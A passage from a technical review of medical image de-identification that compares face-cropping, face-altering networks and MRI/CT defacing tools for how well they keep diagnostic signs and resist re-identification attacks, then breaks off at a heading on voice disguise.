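Cropping works best when the disease is far from the features that identify the patient. A close-up of a mole on the side of the jaw need not include the eyes, eyebrows, nose or mouth. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) suggests sharing fairly close views that don't show the whole face. Ordinary face recognition is unlikely to identify someone from a small patch of skin. However, the doctor can't see the surrounding area to check, for example, whether a rash affects both cheeks, and people who know the patient may still recognise a tattoo, a birthmark or an unusual scar.

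If a rash covers much of the face, a dermatologist could instead mask all four main features and leave most of the skin visible. Such masks had a 33.93% match rate, so they suit a restricted teaching file better than a public dataset.

The same is true of a tight crop around one diseased eye. Colleagues at a lecture are unlikely to recognise the patient, but anyone who downloads the picture can try face or iris recognition on it. Preston and colleagues recommend asking for consent even when doctors disguise the face. They suggest that the consent form name the method used. The form would also confirm that the doctor has discussed with the patient how far the photograph might spread and how well the method works, or the fact that nobody has tested it.

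## Can an altered face keep the signs of disease?

Bars, crops and mosaics hide a patient's identity by removing part of the picture, along with any signs of disease there. Other software replaces the whole face with a different one and is designed to preserve those signs. Research groups have built such systems for eye clinics and stroke units. With the best systems, doctors usually reach the same diagnosis from the altered face as from the original. The evidence that patients stay anonymous is weaker, because most tests used attackers who did not try to undo the change.

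### Averaging and swapping faces

An early method, *k*-same, replaces each face with the average of *k* faces from a collection. Because *k* patients then share one picture, an attacker who traces it to the right group has only a one in *k* chance of naming the right patient. But Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Current Landscape of Generative Adversarial Networks for Facial Deidentification in Dermatology*, point out that averaging dilutes the redness and pigmentation a dermatologist looks for, more so as *k* grows.

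Averaging can also change the shape of an eyelid. Suppose one patient in a group of five has a drooping lid with an MRD1 of 1 mm, and the other four have lids at 4 mm. The average is 3.4 mm, which is within the normal range, so the ptosis disappears. If four lids are at 1 mm and one is at 4 mm, the average is 1.6 mm, and the healthy person seems to have ptosis. A hospital could average only patients with the same disease, but it may not have enough patients if the disease is rare.

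Face swapping replaces the patient's features with another person's but keeps the patient's pose and expression. The networks that do this learn mostly from public photographs and are trained to produce faces like the ones in them. Few people in those photographs have a severe rash or a growth on the eyelid, so a network can easily smooth these signs away.

Park and colleagues tried two published methods on photographs of skin diseases, and both lost signs of disease. One combines the identity from one picture with the pose and expression from another. It carried over the pose and expression but not the redness or pigmentation. The other redraws the face from a few outlines, and it kept these signs on the forehead but mostly lost them lower down. Newer software can also add false signs. When Tian and colleagues used an AI image model to redraw the faces of eye patients, the results looked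 convincing but showed random signs of disease.

### A mask drawn from measurements

The digital mask, which Yang and colleagues published in 2022, discards the photograph and keeps only measurements taken from it. The software turns a video of the patient into one of a plain, computer-drawn face that moves the same way.

For each frame, a neural network first marks landmarks on the face. The software then adjusts a 3D model of a head until its points line up with those landmarks. It does so by minimising

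*E* = Σ ‖*L*ᵢ − Π(*M*ᵢ)‖²,

where *L*ᵢ is the position of landmark *i* in the picture, *M*ᵢ is the matching point on the 3D model, and Π projects that point onto the flat picture. The model describes the head with one list of numbers for its shape and another for its movement. The software works out the shape from the first frame and then updates only the movement.

The head model is too coarse for the eyes, so the software fits a more detailed eyelid model in the same way, using landmarks and four lines, including the edges of the lids and the fold above the eye. Finally, it treats each eyeball as a sphere and works out from the iris where the eye is pointing. All three steps take about 25 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary computer with a graphics card, which is fast enough for live video.

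Yang and colleagues tested the mask on 405 people from four kinds of eye clinic. Three ophthalmologists from each clinic watched the original and masked videos of their own clinic's patients and judged whether each eye was abnormal. For misaligned eyes, ptosis and nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), the majority diagnoses from the two versions agreed with a κ of 0.85 to 0.93. For thyroid eye disease, κ was 0.80 in the right eye.

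These values show that the mask preserves enough detail for a yes-or-no judgement, but not that a clinic could take measurements from it. The redrawn eyelids were off by an average of 1.2% to 1.6% of the distance between the eyes. That is 0.8 to 1 mm in an adult whose eyes are 63 mm apart, and a difference of half a millimetre can matter in ptosis.

The mask also cannot show signs that its models do not include. The eyelid model adds a weighted mixture of prepared shape changes to a standard eyelid, and no mixture produces a tumour. The mask cannot show redness in the eye either. Yang and colleagues list redness, swollen lids and tumours as unsolved problems. Doctors use swelling as one of the signs to diagnose thyroid eye disease, which may be why κ was lowest for that disease.

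In Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, participants matched 27.3% of the masked pictures to the right face, compared with 91.3% of the crops. Random guessing among the six options would give about 17%. Three face recognition systems also searched for each masked patient among ordinary pictures of all 405 patients. Each system's top match was correct less than 2% of the time, compared with 0.25% expected by chance.

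### Comparing masks with masks

The recognisers had to match a computer-drawn mask to a photograph, which is hard. An attacker who has the masking software can make this easier by running photographs of named people through it and comparing masks with masks.

Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye (2023), in *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, tested this attack. They could not run the original mask because the published code was incomplete, so they used a similar 3D face model and public videos of 555 people. When they compared masks with photographs, the rank-1 rate was 0.7%, close to the 0.5% the original study found with the same type of recogniser. When they compared masks with other masks, the rate was 52%.

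An attacker can identify some patients without recovering the photograph. The mask discards the patient's skin and hair but keeps the shape of the head, which was enough to identify 52% of the people. Meeus and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because they left out the detailed eyes and used a recogniser not trained on masks.

The mask's designers objected in *Reply to* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) that the people in the videos were not patients, that each hospital could keep its own 3D model secret, and that Meeus and colleagues had taken both masks of each person from the same video. The last objection is the strongest, because a real attacker would have to use a picture from another day, and the two masks would probably match less well. Secrecy is a weaker defence because a hospital that wants to use the mask widely has to give the software to many people, any of whom could leak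 it.

The reply also restated the goal as reducing the risk of identification, which is more modest than the original paper's claim that the mask would "irreversibly erase identifiable features". The true rate for patients filmed on different days is probably between 0.5% and 52%, too wide a range for a hospital to rely on.

Yang and colleagues showed 317 outpatients videos and masked versions of the same videos, then gave them a questionnaire. About 80% said they had privacy concerns, and Wearable Technologies' *Digital Mask to Protect Patients’ Privacy* reports that over 80% thought the mask would ease these concerns. Patients who thought well of the mask also tended to trust doctors and medical platforms more, and those with more trust were more willing to share their information.

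The survey had no comparison group, so it does not show that offering a mask makes patients share more. Among the respondents, 82% had a university degree, so they may not be typical patients. They also answered before Meeus and colleagues published their attack. Patients might feel differently if the consent form mentioned the attack.

### Changing the face and putting the signs back

ROFI, the system that Tian and colleagues built for eye clinics, keeps the parts of the picture that show disease and changes the rest. It works in four steps:

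1. A sign detector divides the eye region into small areas and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for signs of disease.
2. A second network changes the features of the whole face. A private key, which is a list of 512 random numbers, determines what the new face looks like.
3. Wherever the detector's score is above 0.5, ROFI puts the patient's original features back.
4. Two more networks smooth the joins and turn the result into a realistic photograph.

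To train the detector, doctors labelled each picture only as healthy or diseased and did not have to outline the signs of disease. The detector scores each area of a picture and uses the highest score for the whole picture. Training adjusts the network until that score fits the label. To give a diseased picture a high score, the network has to find at least one area that looks different from healthy eyes. ROFI can therefore keep a tumour that nobody has described in advance.

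Tian and colleagues used a face recogniser to train the network that changes the face. The recogniser computes embeddings of the original and altered pictures, and training lowers the cosine similarity between them. Training also rewards the system for restoring the original when given the right key and for producing a stranger's face when given a wrong one.

The cut-off of 0.5 balances privacy against diagnosis. With a cut-off of 0.1, ROFI puts back more of the original face. A recogniser then failed to identify 92.0% of patients, and a diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.913. With a cut-off of 0.9, the recogniser failed on 97.0% of patients, but the AUROC fell to 0.862. At 0.5, the figures were 96.5% and 0.913, so this cut-off gave most of the increase in privacy with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

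Tian and colleagues developed ROFI on pictures of 11,836 patients from a Shanghai hospital. They tested it on 231 other patients from that hospital, and on 246 and 48 patients from two hospitals elsewhere in China. Three doctors chose each patient's disease from a list, once from the original picture and once from the altered one. Agreement between the two choices (κ) was above 0.81 for every disease at every hospital.

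The doctors also sorted the pictures into healthy and diseased, and with ROFI they missed no diseased patients. The paper gives this 100% sensitivity a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, which is too narrow for the smallest hospital. Even if all 48 of its patients had been ill, finding every one would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

The study also compared ROFI with other ways of altering a face, including G2Face, a general-purpose method that also uses a key. These are the results for the Shanghai patients:

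| Method | κ for disorders of the conjunctiva | AUROC of a diagnostic model | Patients the AdaCos recogniser failed to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face redrawn by an AI image model | 0.24 | 0.74 | 93.1% |
| Face swap (SimSwap) | 0.52 | 0.80 | 74.9% |
| Digital mask | 0.10 | 0.79 | 94.8% |
| G2Face | 0.45 | 0.88 | 93.5% |
| ROFI | 0.92 | 0.91 | 96.5% |

The digital mask worked well for ptosis and thyroid eye disease, which change the shape of the eyelids, but failed on tumours. At the second hospital, its κ was 0.07 for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and 0.10 for melanoma of the conjunctiva. ROFI's κ for the same two cancers was 0.97 and 1.

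ROFI's developers ran this comparison, and the version of the mask they tested may not have performed as well as it can. They found an average eyelid error of 8.25% for the mask, but its designers had reported less than 2%. The two teams may have measured the error differently. But if the published code was as incomplete as Meeus and colleagues found, Tian and colleagues may also have had to build part of the mask themselves. The mask's failure on tumours is more believable because its designers had predicted it.

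The AUROC figures come from very few people. Tian and colleagues trained the diagnostic models on 60% of the 231 Shanghai patients and tested them on 30%, about 70 people. At the second hospital, the AUROC with ROFI was only 0.79.

ROFI also preserves the type of disease better than its exact extent. When doctors outlined basal cell carcinomas on the original and altered pictures, the outlines had a Dice score of 0.74, where 1 would mean they overlapped exactly. A doctor could recognise the cancer in the altered picture but should not use that picture to check whether the cancer has grown.

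ROFI left some patients identifiable. ArcFace, the stronger of the two recognisers, matched about 12 of the 231 patients (5.2%) to the right identity-card photograph. Random guessing would match one on average if the comparison set held only those 231 people. An iris recogniser's success rate fell from 74% on the originals to 0.9% after ROFI altered them. Five human participants matched ROFI's pictures to the right person in 14 of 1,200 trials, compared with 42 for the digital mask.

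### Keeping only the eyes or the movements

Digital FaceDefender is a simpler system that pastes the patient's eyes onto a synthetic face (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Facial Privacy Protection for Ocular Diagnosis*). It finds 52 landmarks around the eyes and brows, stretches or rotates the eye region to fit the new face, matches the colours and blurs the edges.

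The researchers tested the system on photographs of 500 people in five poses. ArcFace ranked the right person first in 0% to 4% of searches, depending on the pose, and the average similarity between altered and original faces was 0.31. But these searches used the whole face, most of which was synthetic. An attacker would do better to crop the picture to the eyes, which are the patient's own. When Tian and colleagues searched with ordinary crops of a single eye, ArcFace identified more than a quarter of the patients.

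Tan and colleagues also report κ values of 0.37 for the left eye and 0.45 for the right. These measure agreement between ophthalmologists' diagnoses and an automatic rule based on distances within the eye, so they are not directly comparable with ROFI's higher values. They also do not show whether doctors reach the same diagnosis before and after the alteration. For example, matching the colours to a synthetic face could change the redness of an eye without this being reflected in the κ values.

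Cai and colleagues designed SafeTriage, a system for suspected stroke, to transfer a patient's movements onto a synthetic face. It uses a motion-transfer model, which makes the person in a still picture move like a different person in a video.

Such models learn mainly from videos of healthy people, so they tend to lose the small lip movements and uneven features that can indicate a stroke. To try to prevent this, SafeTriage takes the landmarks and the edges around the eyes, nose and mouth from the first frame of the patient's video. An image generator uses them to draw a synthetic face with the same pose and unevenness. The motion-transfer model starts from this face, so it does not have to create the unevenness itself.

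Cai and colleagues made synthetic videos of 113 emergency patients, 66 of whom had had a stroke. Four computer-vision specialists rated the videos' realism, and all four gave 38 of them the top rating. One clinician then compared these 38 with the originals and found that about three-quarters, or about 29 of the 113 videos, kept the diagnostic patterns. Nobody checked the other 75, so the true proportion could be higher, but the clinician saw only the most realistic videos.

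An AI model for detecting stroke gave these results:

| Videos used for training | Videos used for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.69 |
| Synthetic | Real | 0.68 |
| Real | Synthetic | 0.64 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.59 |

A hospital could therefore share synthetic videos to train a model for use on real patients with little loss. But the model was not very good at detecting stroke to begin with, so it may not have used the subtle signs that synthetic videos are most likely to lose. A better model might show a larger drop.

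SafeTriage's privacy test was the least demanding in this group. Cai and colleagues compared the embeddings of real and synthetic frames and found that their similarity fell below the recogniser's threshold for a match. They did not search for the patients in a larger set of people, or test whether an attacker could use what SafeTriage deliberately copies, such as the position of the facial features and the way the face moves.

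### Restoring the original with a key

A face recogniser rated faces that ROFI restored with the right key as 97% similar to the originals, compared with 75% for G2Face. Tian and colleagues argue that doctors need the restored pictures to follow a patient over several years, and that auditors need them to check that a diagnosis belongs to the right person.

Doctors judged whether hormone treatment had helped patients with thyroid eye disease. When they saw only the current picture, κ was 0.28. It rose to 0.89 when they could also see an earlier picture restored by ROFI, but only to 0.39 when the earlier picture was restored by G2Face, which had changed the skin colour and blurred the details.

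This test shows how much doctors gain from seeing an earlier picture, but a hospital does not need a reversible disguise to provide one. It could keep the originals in an encrypted archive and share only altered copies that nobody can restore. Reversibility helps when the altered picture is the only copy, or when a partner who holds altered pictures needs the hospital to restore one. But the hospital then has to guard a key that could expose every picture made with it. Tian and colleagues themselves call key management the most significant ethical hurdle.

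Wei and colleagues call a method reversible if the right key restores something close to the original and the chance that any other key does so is close to zero. Tian and colleagues argue that ROFI makes the chance of a wrong key working this small. Its key consists of 512 numbers of 32 bits each, so there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible keys, far too many to try. They also tried 1,000 random keys on each test picture, and none worked.

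Neither argument proves that the system is secure. Random guessing would also fail against many badly designed ciphers, which attackers usually break by finding a weakness in the method. With a good cipher, a small change to the key produces a completely different result, but a neural network often gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a key close to the right one might restore most of the face. If so, an attacker would have far fewer than 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possibilities to search. The 1,000 guesses do not test this, because random lists of 512 numbers are almost never close to each other.

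The researchers also tried a more sophisticated attack, using the original pictures to search for one key that would restore every patient's face. A recogniser still failed on 97% of the results. This makes such a key unlikely, but a more serious attack might not need one.

Tian and colleagues also rely on keeping the software confidential, and partners sign an agreement before receiving it. But their paper lists a public website for the code and the trained model, so a hospital should assume that attackers have the software and that only the key is secret.

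### Training a network to undo the disguise

An adaptive attacker can train a network on public photographs and their altered versions to turn altered faces back into the originals. The trained network may also work on altered pictures of people who were not in the training photographs, and the attacker can then run an ordinary face recogniser on the results.

In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network of this kind against each of seven face-altering methods. Training penalised differences between the reconstructed and original faces in pixels, general appearance and face embedding. The table shows how often, on average, five recognisers matched the reconstructed face to the right person in a public collection of face videos.

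| Method | Matched at a false accept rate of 0.1% | Matched at a false accept rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 79% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

Tian and colleagues also tested G2Face and SimSwap. An ordinary recogniser failed to identify 93.5% of patients after G2Face altered their faces, and 74.9% after SimSwap did. In Rosberg and colleagues' study, a trained attacker recovered nearly all the faces altered by the same two methods. The studies used different pictures, and Rosberg and colleagues combined SimSwap with another tool for choosing the new identity. Even so, the difference is too large for a hospital to trust a test with an ordinary recogniser.

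These methods fail because the altered face still contains faint traces of the original. People cannot see the traces, and ordinary recognisers ignore them, but a network can learn to read them if it has enough examples. HYDRO tries to destroy them. It first changes the face in much the same way as the other methods. It then mixes random noise into the result, so that a picture *x* becomes

α*x* + σε,

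where ε is fresh noise and σ sets its strength. Finally, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, cleans up the face.

Rosberg and colleagues also tested HYDRO with some of these steps missing. Without the noise and the clean-up, the attacker's reconstructions matched 97% of the time at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Weak noise alone reduced this to 4% but ruined the picture. Adding the clean-up restored the picture's quality but raised the match rate to 14%. Stronger noise before the clean-up lowered the rate to 8%. An attacker who trained a larger network or used more examples might do better than that.

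HYDRO preserved gaze and expression well, but Rosberg and colleagues tested it on public pictures and videos of faces and did not ask doctors to diagnose anything. Noise can remove a faint lesion as easily as a faint trace of identity. Because the diffusion model was trained on public photographs, it might then replace the lesion with healthy skin. A clinical version could restore the signs of disease after the noise step, as ROFI does after changing the face. But the noise would not protect the restored areas, and an attacker could focus on them.

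Attackers may also be able to interfere before the software alters the picture. FIVA and several similar systems use a face recogniser to work out who is in the picture, so they can choose a different identity. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026), Rosberg, Englund and colleagues made small changes to pictures that caused this recogniser to misread the face. FIVA then chose an identity different from the mistaken one, which sometimes left the real person recognisable.

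Without the attack, recognisers matched an average of 0.17% of FIVA's altered faces to the originals, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. With the attack, they matched up to 9% when the changes were designed using a different recogniser from the one inside FIVA, and 20% when the attacker had FIVA's own. A simple smoothing filter removed much of the risk from noise-like changes. In a hospital, the attacker would need access to the original picture or the camera app, so this is a smaller threat than reconstruction. However, disease might also change a face in a way that accidentally confuses the recogniser.

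None of these studies tested a medical system against a network trained on pairs of original and altered faces. Meeus and colleagues came closest when they compared masks with masks, but they used an ordinary recogniser and a stand-in for the real mask. Tan and colleagues built 3D models from their altered faces and compared them with ordinary photographs, the kind of comparison that had made the digital mask look safe. Cai and colleagues did not simulate an attacker who knew their method.

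ROFI may be especially vulnerable to reconstruction because it is reversible. Its restoring network can rebuild the original almost perfectly from the altered picture and the key. The key is a list of random numbers with no information about the patient, so the altered picture must still contain the information about the face. HYDRO resists reconstruction by adding noise that destroys this information, and the same noise would probably stop ROFI from restoring the face.

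Wei and colleagues treat reversibility and privacy as independent, and in principle they are. A well-encrypted file contains everything about the original and reveals almost nothing without the key. But cryptographers design ciphers to do this and spend years trying to break them. Tian and colleagues trained ROFI to fool a face recogniser, which is a much easier test.

Researchers could test ROFI directly by altering a large public collection of faces with a new random key for each picture, training a network to reconstruct the originals from the altered pictures, and then trying to identify patients the network had never seen. If the rank-1 rate stayed near the 3% to 5% that ordinary recognisers achieved, the evidence that ROFI protects privacy would be much stronger than for any other system that doctors have tested for diagnosis. If it rose towards the rates for G2Face, hospitals would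 have to treat ROFI's altered pictures almost as carefully as the originals.

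## What happens to medical AI when the face is removed from a head scan?

Defacing removes or replaces the facial part of a head scan, which prevents most matches to photographs. The scan includes the face only because it surrounds the part the doctor wants to see, so removing it should lose less medical information than altering a photograph of a drooping eyelid. But defacing can also change the results AI produces from the rest of the scan, and it leaves the brain, which can identify the patient too.

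### Turning a scan into a face

An MRI or CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, small cells that each have a brightness. Air is dark and skin is brighter. Rendering software picks a brightness between the two, treats everything above it as part of the head and discards loose specks. It then covers the outer boundary with a mesh of triangles and renders the mesh under simulated light from several angles. The result resembles a plaster bust. It shows the shape of the brow, nose and jaw but no hair or skin colour, and lying in the scanner may have distorted the face slightly.

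*Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could match such pictures to real people. The researchers photographed 84 volunteers who had had an MRI scan in the previous three months, using five slightly different angles for each person. They made ten pictures from each scan and trained Microsoft's face recognition software on them. When given the photographs, the software ranked the correct scan first for 70 volunteers (83%), compared with about one expected by chance, and in the top five for 80 (95%).

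These were detailed research scans. Hospital scans often have thicker slices or leave out part of the face, which makes the rendered face harder to recognise. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* cites an experiment with CT scans in which the recognition rate differed more than fivefold between slices 3.5 mm and 6 mm thick.

### Finding a known person or naming a stranger

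The 2019 experiment simulates an attack by someone who suspects that a neighbour took part in a dementia study. The attacker has photographs of the neighbour and a copy of the study's scans, and only has to pick the right scan. A correct match could reveal the neighbour's diagnosis, memory test scores and genetic data. An attacker who starts with an unnamed scan and tries to identify the patient has a much harder task, because the patient could be almost anyone. Clunie, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, call the first attack "population-to-sample" and the second "sample-to-population".

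As in any face search, accuracy depends mostly on the number of candidates. If each wrong face had a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one, the right one would come first about 92% of the time among 84 faces, but almost never among a million. So the 83% result does not mean that someone could name 83% of the people in a public collection of scans.

The MIDI Task Group complained in 2023 that other articles had repeated the 83% figure uncritically. It knew of no successful attack using face recognition, although many head scans had been public for years, and concluded that "the sky is not falling yet".

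There still seem to be no known attacks outside research, since the 2026 papers that warn about the risk rely on experiments. For example, *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which free software identified 50% of research participants from rendered MRI scans in under ten minutes. The lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance, because someone who identifies a patient out of curiosity or for blackmail has no reason to publish the result, and the patient may never find out how it happened.

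### Three ways to remove a face

QuickShear removes the face with a single straight cut. It first identifies which voxels belong to the brain. On the middle slice, seen from the side, it draws an outline around the brain like a stretched rubber band. It uses this outline to place a line between the brain and the face, leaving a small gap to protect the brain, and extends the line sideways into a plane. It then blanks everything in front of the plane. The method is quick, but it can remove the eyes and much of the jaw, and if it misidentifies the brain, the cut will be in the wrong place.

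PyDeface uses a template, a standard head with the face already marked. It moves, turns and stretches the template until it lines up with the patient's head, then blanks every voxel that falls under the marked face. Because it adjusts the whole template at once, it cannot follow every contour of an individual face. In one example it left the tops of the eyes in place.

The third tool, mri_reface, gives every patient the same average face. Its developers made this face by combining scans of 177 people aged 30 to 89 (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021, *Changing the face of neuroimaging research*). The software bends the average head to fit the patient's head, but it only moves and stretches the face as a whole, so the face keeps its average shape. It then adjusts the brightness to match the patient's scan, copies in the new face and ears, and blends the edges. It never alters voxels inside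 the brain area.

An MRI scan can wrap around, so that the tip of the nose appears in the air behind the head. An attacker could cut out this piece and reattach it, as Schwarz and colleagues did in their tests. To prevent this, mri_reface also replaces suspiciously bright voxels in the air around the head with random noise.

### Getting the face back

Defacing makes recognition harder but not impossible. In their 2021 study, Schwarz and colleagues matched 97% of 157 volunteers' scans to photographs before defacing, and 28% to 38% after defacing with popular tools, which included PyDeface but not QuickShear. Their own tool, mri_reface, did about as well as the best of the others, at 28% to 30%. According to the workshop summary by Clunie and colleagues, a newer version lowered the rate to 8% for MRI and 5% for CT, though these figures also come from the tool's developers.

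An attacker can also try to rebuild the missing face. In Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole head MRI* (2025), diffusion models filled in the faces of defaced scans, and the results were closer to the real faces than an average face was. The bone and soft tissue left in the scan probably limit what the missing face could look like.

This attack has not worked against mri_reface so far. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it on 469 scans in *Red Teaming mri_reface*. The attacker first has to remove the false face, whose edges are hard to find. The researchers tried cutting it away with another defacing tool, and also tried locating it by running mri_reface a second time and using small differences between the two results. Even when they retrained the diffusion model for this task, the rebuilt faces were no closer to the real ones than an average face.

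Schwarz, the main developer of mri_reface, was one of the researchers. They also judged success by the distance between the face surfaces. An independent test with face recognition software would be more convincing.

### What the AI loses

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, ran all three tools on scans of 600 people and compared how well AI worked before and after. They used 200 scans for each of three tasks:

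- On MRI scans of patients with normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, two programs outlined the fluid-filled spaces called ventricles.
- On MRI scans of patients with brain tumours, AI models that read both images and text answered questions about whether there was a cancer, what type it was and whether it was getting worse.
- On CT scans from emergency departments, another model wrote a radiology report.

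The researchers also inspected every defaced scan by eye.

| Measure | Original | QuickShear | PyDeface | mri_reface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with recognisable parts of the face left | – | 14–19% | 5–10% | 0% |
| Scans with damage to the brain or other non-facial tissue | – | 5–8% | 3–4% | 0% |
| Overlap with an expert's outline of the ventricles (SLANT program) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
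| The same overlap (FreeSurfer program) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Correct answers about tumours when software chose the slices | 38.8% | 28.4% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Correct answers about tumours when a radiologist chose the slices | 55.9% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 55.1% |
| Doctors' average rating of the CT reports, out of 6 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.35 |

Wang, Dai and colleagues say that QuickShear lowered the Dice score, a measure of overlap, by up to 9%, and that results with mri_reface stayed within 3% to 5% of the originals.

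That summary makes mri_reface look safer than the table does. When software chose the slices, the share of correct answers about tumours fell by 4.1 percentage points, more than a tenth of the original score. The fall was only 0.8 points when a radiologist chose them, so much of the loss may come from the choice of slices.

The doctors' ratings of the CT reports roughly halved with all three tools. Automatic scores barely changed, because they count the words and phrases a report shares with the hospital's own report. A report can share most of its words with the correct one and still miss a haemorrhage. The doctors checked for such errors, so their ratings are a better guide to whether a hospital could use the reports.

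The size of that drop needs confirming. One of the three doctors gave every report from the original scans a score of 5, which is odd given that the doctors did not know which scans had been defaced. The paper describes defacing only the 200 test scans, so the model had probably learned from intact heads. Wang, Dai and colleagues recommend training models on defaced scans, which might recover some of the loss.

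For the patients with hydrocephalus, a neurologist also measured the Evans ratio, which is the width of the front part of the ventricles divided by the inner width of the skull. A ratio above 0.3 suggests the disease. The average was 0.366 both before and after mri_reface, but individual patients' ratios changed by 0.018 on average. A ratio of 0.31 could therefore drop below the threshold. The tool may not have caused these changes, because 0.018 is about 5% of the average ratio, and the neurologist accepted differences of up to 5% between repeated measurements of the same scan.

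### Why the rest of the scan changes

The ventricles lie deep in the brain, which mri_reface leaves untouched, but Clunie and colleagues explain how defacing can still affect measurements there. Analysis software often starts by aligning the patient's head with a standard head, and the nose affects the fit. If the fit is slightly off, the software looks for every part of the brain in slightly the wrong place.

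Some programs also identify a tissue by comparing its brightness with the rest of the image, so blanking or replacing the face changes the comparison. Removing the brow ridge affects measurements of the brain's frontal lobe, because the two lie within a few millimetres of each other. But modern recognition software relies on the brow ridge more than any other part of the face.

These effects can be very small. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study, has shared more than 120,000 brain images of over 2,800 people. Schwarz, Choe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implementation and validation of face de-identification (de-facing) in ADNI4* that ADNI left the faces in for years. Its leaders feared that defacing would spoil brain measurements, and in 2004 nobody had shown that face recognition worked on scans. They changed their minds after Schwarz showed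 them his results in late 2018.

ADNI asked a committee to choose a tool and excluded Schwarz from designing the first comparison because he had developed one of the candidates. The committee considered 11 tools and tested four, including mri_reface but not QuickShear or PyDeface, on 183 scans of 61 people. All four had only small effects on brain measurements. Schwarz, Tosun and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*, report that the committee chose mri_reface mainly because it had not altered the brain in any scan. In a second test on 100 people, one set of brain measurements changed by less than 0.05% on average.

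The ADNI test suited mri_reface well. The tool's average head came from people close in age to ADNI's participants, about a third of whom had Alzheimer's disease, and ADNI's scans follow a common standard. The hospital scans in the study by Wang, Dai and colleagues were more varied, and many of the patients had enlarged ventricles or tumours. At ADNI, trained analysts also inspect each defaced scan and correct any failures by hand. A hospital that runs the software without such checks cannot count on the same results.

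### When the disease is near the face

Defacing is riskier when the disease lies close to the part the software removes. A meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, can grow just under the skull. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) describes a tool for meningioma scans that leaves the brain and everything within 7 mm of it unchanged. This margin would not help a patient with cancer of the jaw or mouth.

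Wang, Lee and colleagues tested defacing on radiotherapy scans from 88 patients with brain tumours and 97 with head and neck cancer. Each patient also had a dose map showing how much radiation each part of the body should receive. The researchers altered each map to match the defaced scan, then compared it with the original map. Roughly, a point passed if a dose within 3% of the original appeared within 3 mm, and a map passed if at least 95% of its points did.

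| Tool | Brain maps that passed | Head and neck maps that passed |
|---|---|---|
| QuickShear | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| mri_reface | at least 98.9% | 24.4% |
| Carina's deidentifier | 98.9% | 91.5% |

Carina's deidentifier is a commercial tool that covers the face with a blurred mask. It can process dose maps directly, but mri_reface cannot, so the researchers wrote software to transfer its changes from the CT scan to the map. This transfer may explain some of the failures, but it worked well for brain patients. The main problem is therefore probably that an average face made from brain scans does not fit the more varied anatomy in head and neck scans.

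None of the tools changed the dose to the tumour. The errors were in nearby parts such as the eyes, mouth and jaw. No hospital would plan treatment on a defaced scan, but researchers might use shared scans to study side effects. QuickShear changed the mouth's measured volume by an average of 51% in the head and neck patients, which would make the data useless for studying how radiation causes a dry mouth.

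QuickShear gave the best privacy in this study. When face recognition software checked whether a defaced scan and an original scan came from the same patient, its AUROC was 0.61 to 0.74 with QuickShear and 0.70 to 0.91 with mri_reface. These figures do not show how often someone could match a defaced scan to a photograph, because the software compared each defaced scan with its own original.

Other defacing tools also perform poorly on scans of these patients. Wang, Lee and colleagues cite a study that tried eight defacing methods on MRI scans of 55 people with head and neck cancer. Five produced unusable results, and the other three failed on 18% to 29% of the scans. Restricting access to such collections is better than defacing them.

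### The brain identifies people too

Even perfect defacing leaves the brain in the scan, and brains differ enough for software to tell people apart. In a 2026 conference paper, Bajar and colleagues tested four defacing methods and still re-identified 66% to 73% of the people by comparing their brains.

A few simple brain measurements can be enough to match scans of the same person. In their later study of embeddings, Bajar and colleagues also used software to take 15 anatomical measurements from each brain scan. In a dataset of 150 people, with some scans taken years apart, the closest match to a scan was another scan of the same person 75% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

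Removing the skull and everything else outside the brain does not stop someone from linking a person's scans across datasets. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*. They aligned the scans with standard software and compared the images directly, without training a neural network, so an attacker would need little expertise.

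But the attacker would need another scan of the same person, with a name attached. Most people have photographs online but not brain scans, so the MIDI Task Group did not consider the brain a practical risk for public data. The risk is greater from someone who already has access to named scans, such as an employee of another hospital where the patient had an MRI. Linking two nameless scans can also cause harm if one dataset gives the person's age and town and the other gives their diagnosis.

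Defacing reliably makes a scan much harder to match to a photograph, provided that somebody checks that the face has gone, but it does not guarantee that the scan is anonymous. A hospital that shares defaced scans still has to consider who will receive them and what other scans those people can see.

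## Can a patient's voice be disguised without losing the signs of disease?

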